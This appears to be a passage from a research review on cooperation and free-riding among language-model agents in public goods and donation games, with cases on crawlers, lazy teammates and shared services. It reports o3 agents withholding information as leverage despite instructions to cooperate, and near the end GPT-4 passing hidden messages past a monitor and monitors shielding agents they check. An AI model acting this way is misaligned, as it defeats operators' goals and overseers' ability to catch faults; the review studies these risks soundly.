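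Agents also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Because partners lacked a record only in the first round, a general decline in cooperation over the rounds would produce the same difference as a failure to reward good behaviour.

Welfare was lower with the fuller records, and in the prisoner's dilemma agents did better when they saw two past rounds instead of three, which fits the results of *The Memory Curse*. A lower chance of another round also tended to raise average payoffs, although it should weaken the incentive to cooperate. The scoring may explain this, because a lower chance puts more weight on early rounds. If cooperation declines over the course of a game, that weighting raises the score even when agents behave the same way.

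Reputation worked better when agents could explain their judgements. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a donation game in which one agent can give up c points so that another gains a larger number, b. The two then switch roles and move on to new partners, and no pair meets twice. After each decision, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. A donor who refuses keeps c points but may lose b in the next round if the next donor has read the message. If a point in the next round is worth γ points now, giving is worthwhile when γ is at least c/b.

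The messages consistently increased cooperation, and simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace them. This result supports Tewolde's suggestion that the agents in *CoopEval* lacked a shared norm. Cooperation is easier to sustain in the donation game than in a public goods game, though, because refusing to give punishes only the intended agent.

Zhu and colleagues also dispute the claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative. They found that reasoning models gave when reputation made it worthwhile and withheld when it did not, while chat models often gave too much. Without messages, where a selfish agent should never give, GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time, but two other chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, never gave.

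### What mediators and contracts require

In *CoopEval*, a program carried out every mediator's plan and collected every payment. In other settings, a contract needs someone who can observe what each player contributes and make free-riders pay. Without enforcement, a lone free-rider can refuse to pay and keep the full 2 points. The players also need a form of payment worth about as much to the recipient as to the payer.

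A mediator needs no payments, but it must control the actions of the players who delegate to it. If those players can withdraw their contributions afterwards, the dilemma returns. They must also trust the mediator to follow its published plan.

Both arrangements depend on knowing who belongs to the group. Anyone who shares in the pot without signing can free-ride on everyone who signed. Requiring everyone to sign prevents this in a closed group but becomes impractical as the group grows. If each agent independently signs 95% of the time, all the agents in a group of three sign 86% of the time, compared with less than 1% in a group of a hundred. Repetition requires only that agents meet again and can see what the others did, without any need for enforcement or unanimous consent.

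A contract that helps its signatories can harm others, for instance by enforcing collusion between sellers. Tewolde therefore argues that evaluations should identify who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it. He also cautions that *CoopEval* tested only one or two versions of each rule, so a different reputation system or voting procedure could change the ranking.

Agents might also cooperate without enforcement if they expect similar agents to make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues told agents how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. The effect was much weaker in the public goods game.

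The payoffs don't explain that weakness. Suppose an agent in *CoopEval*'s public goods game believes each of the other two will switch to contributing with probability b if it contributes. It gives up 0.5 and expects to gain 2 × 0.5 × b, so contributing raises its expected payoff once b exceeds 0.5, the same threshold as in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma. This reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice doesn't cause the others' choices. The similarity score is also easy to abuse, since some models cooperated even when it was random noise.

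### Agents that always contribute

An operator who cannot change the rules could add agents that contribute unconditionally. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in groups of ten over ten rounds, with m = 0.3. Each group contained zero, one or two scripted agents, called anchors, that always contributed everything. The others all ran GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. They saw either each agent's contribution or only the group average, and the prompt told them either that the game would last ten rounds or that it would continue indefinitely. Each combination of conditions ran three times.

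Every agent started with 10 tokens and carried its wealth from round to round. If everyone contributed everything, wealth would triple each round and reach 590,490 tokens per agent, while a group that never contributed would stay at 10 each. An anchor among free-riders gets back only 30% of what it contributes, so it still sets an example but has only 3 tokens left to contribute after one round and 0.9 after two.

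Without anchors, the other agents' contributions typically began at about 55% of their wealth and fell by an estimated 3.1 percentage points a round. One anchor almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of 1.2 points a round. Showing individual contributions helped about as much as one anchor. These rates are for DeepSeek-V3, the reference model in the regression. GPT-4.1's contributions started higher and fell faster, while Gemini's rose by about 1.3 points a round even without anchors. Hu and colleagues do not highlight any effect on contributions during these ten rounds from knowing when the game would end.

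Ilami and Heydari's results contradict the finding that visibility helps. Their groups of ten contributed less when agents could see each other's contributions. They used the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so the effect may depend on the model.

Before each decision, the agents also predicted what the others would contribute. With two anchors, their predictions fell about 5 points further below the true average, and their own contributions fell about 4 points further below their predictions. Hu and colleagues conclude that anchors made agents more pessimistic and more inclined to free-ride, but the arithmetic requires the two shortfalls together to be about this large. If the eight ordinary agents contribute 60% on average and the two anchors contribute 100%, the other nine agents in each ordinary agent's group contribute about 69% on average. The ordinary agents must therefore fall about 9 points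 short of that average, even if they all contribute the same amount.

After the ten rounds, each agent played a single round with nine strangers and no anchors, keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Having played with anchors made no significant difference to contributions overall. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 of 10 tokens, Gemini much more, and GPT-4.1 very little. Hu and colleagues infer that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm of cooperation.

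The test can't establish that, because only the summary could carry anything over to the new game. That game also had no later rounds, so even a committed conditional cooperator would have less reason to contribute.

GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, contributing more to the strangers if it had previously played with two anchors and visible contributions. Hu and colleagues describe its earlier cooperation under those conditions as a show for an audience, and say that it returned to self-interest once the scrutiny ended. But in their results, this was the only combination whose effect lasted into the new game, which suggests the opposite.

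## What free-riding costs large populations and deployed systems

The language-model groups described so far had at most ten members in the public goods game, partly because experimenters had to query a model for every choice. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had models write their strategies in advance as short programs. Up to 256 of these programs then played 20 rounds together.

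### Strategies written as code

Willis and colleagues used three small models at low reasoning effort: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model first described a strategy in words and then translated it into code. Using code saves money and separates strategy from reading comprehension, since models that choose round by round can miss patterns as simple as an opponent copying their moves. Developers can also read and test a program before releasing it, which matters for assistants that act too quickly for users to approve each step. However, a program can adapt only in ways its author wrote into it.

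Each model wrote 512 collective strategies and 512 selfish ones for each of three games. The prompts for collective strategies used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and those for selfish strategies used words such as "opportunistic". In each round of the public goods game, a player either keeps a point or contributes it to a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all players. Players know the number of rounds and see how many others contributed, but not which ones.

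To compare the strategies, Willis and colleagues ran each one on every possible history of a four-player game with seven rounds. The table shows how often the strategies contributed, averaged over these histories.

| Model | Collective strategies | Selfish strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |

The table's figures weight every history equally, so they are not contribution rates from actual play. Three quarters of the histories (4,096 of 5,461) lead up to the last round, when almost all the selfish strategies keep their point, so the table understates how much these strategies contribute earlier. Gemini's collective strategies also tend to free-ride in the last round, which partly explains their low figure.

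Willis and colleagues then mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in different proportions. For this game, their welfare score runs from 0 to 1, as in *CoopEval*, and equals the share of points contributed. Welfare in the Claude and GPT groups collapsed when collective strategies fell to around 40% of the mix. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, apparently because many of its selfish strategies contributed in the first round.

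The published code shows how such a collapse can happen. GPT's most typical collective strategy contributes in the first round, and afterwards only if at least half the group contributed in the previous round. If the rest of the group never contributes, agents following this rule keep contributing to the end when they make up 60% of the group, but stop permanently after one round when they make up only 40%. Some other collective strategies require fewer contributors, which may be why the collapse came nearer 40% than 50%.

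GPT's most typical selfish strategy keeps its point in the first round and permanently stops contributing after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others contributed. A group made up entirely of this strategy never contributes, because every member waits for the others to start. This is a poor result even for selfish players, who each earn 1 point a round when they could have earned nearly 2 if they had all contributed from the first round until near the end.

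### What happens when users copy each other

Users whose assistant performs poorly may copy what works for someone else. Willis and colleagues gave each of 512 simulated users one of the three models and either a collective or a selfish instruction. In every generation, users played four games in random groups, compared their earnings with those of one random user and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time and a far more successful one at most 73% of the time. Payoffs influenced each decision only modestly, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations.

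The table shows the averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a collective instruction | 40% | 11% |
| Share of possible welfare | 65% | 4% |
| Welfare when payoffs influence copying less | 71% | 19% |
| Welfare when payoffs influence copying more | 49% | 1% |

Copying lowers welfare because free-riders earn more than contributors in the same group, as they did when Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o with o1. Users who copy high earners tend to adopt selfish instructions, so contributions fall. When too few collective strategies remain to keep each other contributing, those strategies stop contributing too. In the large groups, users ended up averaging about 1.04 points a round, though all of them could have earned 2. Selection raised welfare in *CoopEval* under contracts and mediators because those rules made contributing profitable,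 which nothing in this game does.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups partly escape free-riding because some, by chance, contain only collective users. These groups earn so much that other users copy their members. Gemini's collective strategies most resemble a rule of contributing in the first round and then only if all three groupmates contributed in the previous round. As a simplified example of how much group size matters, suppose 40% of users follow this rule and the rest never contribute.

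In groups of four, followers of the rule give up 0.5 points in the first round. There is a 6.4% chance (0.4³) that all three groupmates also follow it, in which case each member earns 1 extra point in each of the remaining 19 rounds. That is an expected gain of 1.2 points, so followers finish about 0.7 points ahead of free-riders on average. They come out ahead as long as at least about 30% of users follow the rule. In groups of 64, all 63 groupmates would have to follow a rule this strict for members to earn the extra points, so followers come out ahead only if about 95% of users already follow it.

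Agents in larger groups also have less incentive to contribute in this experiment. The experiment doubles the pot at every group size, so m is 2/n. As groups grow from four to 64 agents, m falls from 0.5 to 0.03, and an agent's net loss per point contributed rises from 0.5 to 0.97. Willis and colleagues did not separate the effect of this weaker incentive from the effect of group size itself.

An experiment could keep m at 0.5, but a group of 64 would then need a multiplier of 32, and full cooperation would earn each member 32 points instead of 2. The individual's return and the group's gain can't both stay constant as group size changes, so an experiment would need to vary them separately.

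Whether group size or m matters more depends on the players' strategies. In the example above, raising m to 0.5 in groups of 64 would lower the required share of rule-followers only from 95% to 89%, so the high requirement comes mostly from group size. If players instead ignored each other's choices, a contributor in a random group would earn 1 − m less than a free-rider on average, and size would matter only through m. The strategies in the experiment probably fall between these cases. The drop from 65% to 4% is therefore good evidence about large groups with a fixed multiplier, but it doesn't measure the effect of size alone.

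The simulated users care only about payoffs and have no brand loyalty or switching costs. They also can't talk, choose their groups or build a reputation. Willis and colleagues therefore treat the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

### From tokens to shared services

Willis and colleagues give the example of many AI assistants using the same online service. Each user wants a fast assistant, but if every assistant sends as many requests as it can, the service slows down for everyone. Work in agent teams and the upkeep of shared code or data can have a similar structure.

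| Shared resource | Contribution | Pot | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service with a shared rate limit | Holding back requests that can wait | Capacity left for all users | Sending as many requests as possible |
| Checking work in an agent team | Effort spent testing a teammate's result | A more reliable team answer | Approving the result unchecked |
| Common code or data | Repairs, documentation or hosting costs | Material that everyone can use | Using it without helping to maintain it |

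The linear game only loosely fits an online service. Unlike the game's pot, a service may work normally until it nears its limit and then fail for everyone. This is closer to the game with a catastrophe, in which Huynh and colleagues found that groups could withstand a missing last payment if they had already paid more than their fair share. Spare capacity protects a service in the same way.

Of the three games, the one in which players harvest a renewable resource most resembles the shared service. If everyone harvests intensively in the first round, the resource never recovers. In the copying simulation of this game, groups of four reached 91% of possible welfare and groups of 64 reached 15%.

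### Crawlers on code-hosting sites

The best-documented damage to shared resources comes from crawlers that download web pages in bulk to collect training data for language models. Willis and colleagues cite a March 2025 incident at SourceHut, a small code-hosting company, whose notice about it stayed open for a week (SourceHut, 2025). The company blocked several cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, and eventually made some visitors' browsers solve a computational puzzle before loading a page. DeVault (2025), in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, reported spending 20% to 100% of each week on the problem for months. In June 2026, crawlers got past the usual defences and SourceHut disabled many pages, which disrupted ordinary users (SourceHut, 2026).

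Ryabitsev (2026), in *Creepy crawlies*, reports that git.kernel.org, which hosts the source code of Linux, uses 14 to 16 of its 90 processor cores just to produce pages for crawlers. Legitimate requests make up only about 2% of traffic. Ryabitsev's team introduced a puzzle that made each request take more computation. The crawlers gave up for a few months and then began solving it. A harder puzzle worked for a few more months, but about a third of the roughly 6 million daily requests for commits (individual changes to the code) now get through. The harder puzzle also delays human visitors, since a phone takes several seconds to solve it.

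Selfish incentives explain part of this. Crawler operators get the data while the host pays to serve it, and they disguise their traffic as ordinary home users, which suggests they know hosts want to keep them out. But a careful payoff-maximiser would not crawl this way, because anyone can copy the complete Linux history with a single command. The crawlers instead request the same 1.48 million commits page by page, across 922 near-identical copies of the code, which Ryabitsev blames on crude design.

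These accounts give no evidence that a language model decided how to crawl. The harm also falls mainly on the hosts and their visitors, so the crawling resembles pollution more than a game among equal contributors.

GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, began a tenfold expansion in October 2025, and by February 2026 it was planning for thirty times its current scale. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* links this change to AI agents. On August 17, 2026, the site was down for nearly eight hours. Tsai (2026), in *GitHub Outage*, quotes the company's explanation that demand had outgrown critical components, with monthly commits rising from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April.

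This was a capacity planning failure, and the company's explanation doesn't mention agents breaking limits or ignoring requests to slow down. An engineer Tsai also quotes argues that an overloaded service should reject its least important traffic and make clients slow down. That would enforce restraint without relying on agents to cooperate voluntarily.

### Agents that leave the work to their teammates

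Agents in a team can also free-ride by leaving the work to a teammate. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and a second carries out the steps. Both agents are the same model with different prompts, and training rewards them jointly for a correct final answer. After training, the second agent often left its turn blank or copied the planner.

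Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's access to that agent's text and recording how much the next agent's output changed. Before training, the two agents substantially influenced each other, but training sharply reduced the influence of the agent carrying out the steps. The system's score on a standard set of mathematics problems also fell from 75.0 to 74.4. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 but only partly restored the balance of influence between the agents.

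Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides the learning signal from each attempt by its number of turns. Each turn in a correct two-turn solution gets a weight of one half, compared with one sixth in a correct six-turn solution, so training favours short exchanges. A blank or copied reply helps keep the exchange short.

By the same arithmetic, training should also discourage short failed attempts more strongly than long ones, although Zhang and colleagues state the opposite. The formula therefore explains the laziness only if short attempts succeed often enough. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The shared reward may also contribute, since an agent that writes nothing receives full credit whenever its partner finds the answer.

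The cause here is a poor training signal. Neither agent has a private payoff, so the dominance argument for free-riding doesn't apply. The system was also a research prototype.

Weak participation is common in other agent teams. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 456 records of teams whose members failed to communicate properly. In 186 of them, an agent contributed little or nothing useful, and in 156 the team accepted weak reasoning or failed to use strong evidence. These labels don't show why the failures happened, since an agent that outputs a blank may be leaving the work to others or may have failed at the task.

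So far, the evidence that language models free-ride by calculation comes from experiments, where agents work out that they would get back less than they contribute and then hold back. No publicly documented deployed system appears to show this pattern. Such cases may exist unreported, since companies rarely publish their agents' reasoning.

### One operator with a common goal

A company that runs every agent in a team can tell them all to maximise the team's total. Each contribution is then worth making whenever n × m is above 1, so the dilemma disappears. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from miscoordination, in which agents fail despite sharing a goal. Results from agents with selfish instructions may therefore reveal little about a team with a single owner.

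Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether a common goal is enough to make agents cooperate. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that required pieces of information held by other agents. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The prompt told every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate. The table shows, for four of the eight models, completed tasks as a percentage of what perfect cooperation would achieve.

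| Model | Agents make all choices | Software answers every request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 95% |

The o3 agents could do the work once they had the information, but they often withheld it from each other. In 39% of their private reasoning texts, they wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way. The o3 agents reasoned as if they were trading in a market, although the rules contained none. This is closer to the laboratory pattern than any of the crawler or lazy-agent cases, except that withholding earned these agents nothing.

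Yadav and colleagues also automated the requests, so that agents only had to answer them. Output from o3-mini then fell to 17%, which they attribute to unwillingness to share. That seems doubtful, because o3-mini had answered 95% of requests when agents made their own. The automated system asked every holder for every missing piece in each round, and the volume of messages may have overwhelmed the agents. The evidence that o3 is unwilling to share is stronger, because its written reasoning also suggests this.

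A common goal is therefore not always enough, but a single operator can try other measures. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's output from 17% to about 49% of the maximum. Explicit instructions on when to request, send and submit raised it from 17% to about 31%. An operator can also take the choice away from the agents, as Yadav and colleagues did by having software answer every request.

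Independent owners can't do this for each other and, as Tewolde and colleagues noted, they may not choose cooperative instructions for their own agents. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. The user gains a little flexibility, but other diners can't get a table. Such an assistant may be perfectly aligned with its user, so the restaurants would need a rule to prevent this, such as requiring a deposit.

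### When cooperation harms outsiders

Sellers can also collude without the kind of contract that Tewolde warned about. If two petrol stations both keep their prices high, each gives up the customers it could win by undercutting the other, and both earn more. For the stations, a high price is a contribution and a price cut is free-riding, but drivers pay less when that cooperation fails.

Hammond and colleagues describe evidence that this happened in Germany, where petrol stations widely adopted adaptive pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues conclude that the algorithms, which were not language models, probably learned to collude. The evidence for collusion comes from the margins, not from a record of what the algorithms computed. The outcome would still look like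 a success on a welfare score that counted only the stations' payoffs.

Some methods for supervising AI also depend on agents not cooperating, because one model has to report what another does wrong. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time in passing hidden messages to another model without an equally capable monitor noticing. If a monitor instead protected the agent it was supposed to check, the two would be cooperating at the expense of the people relying on it.
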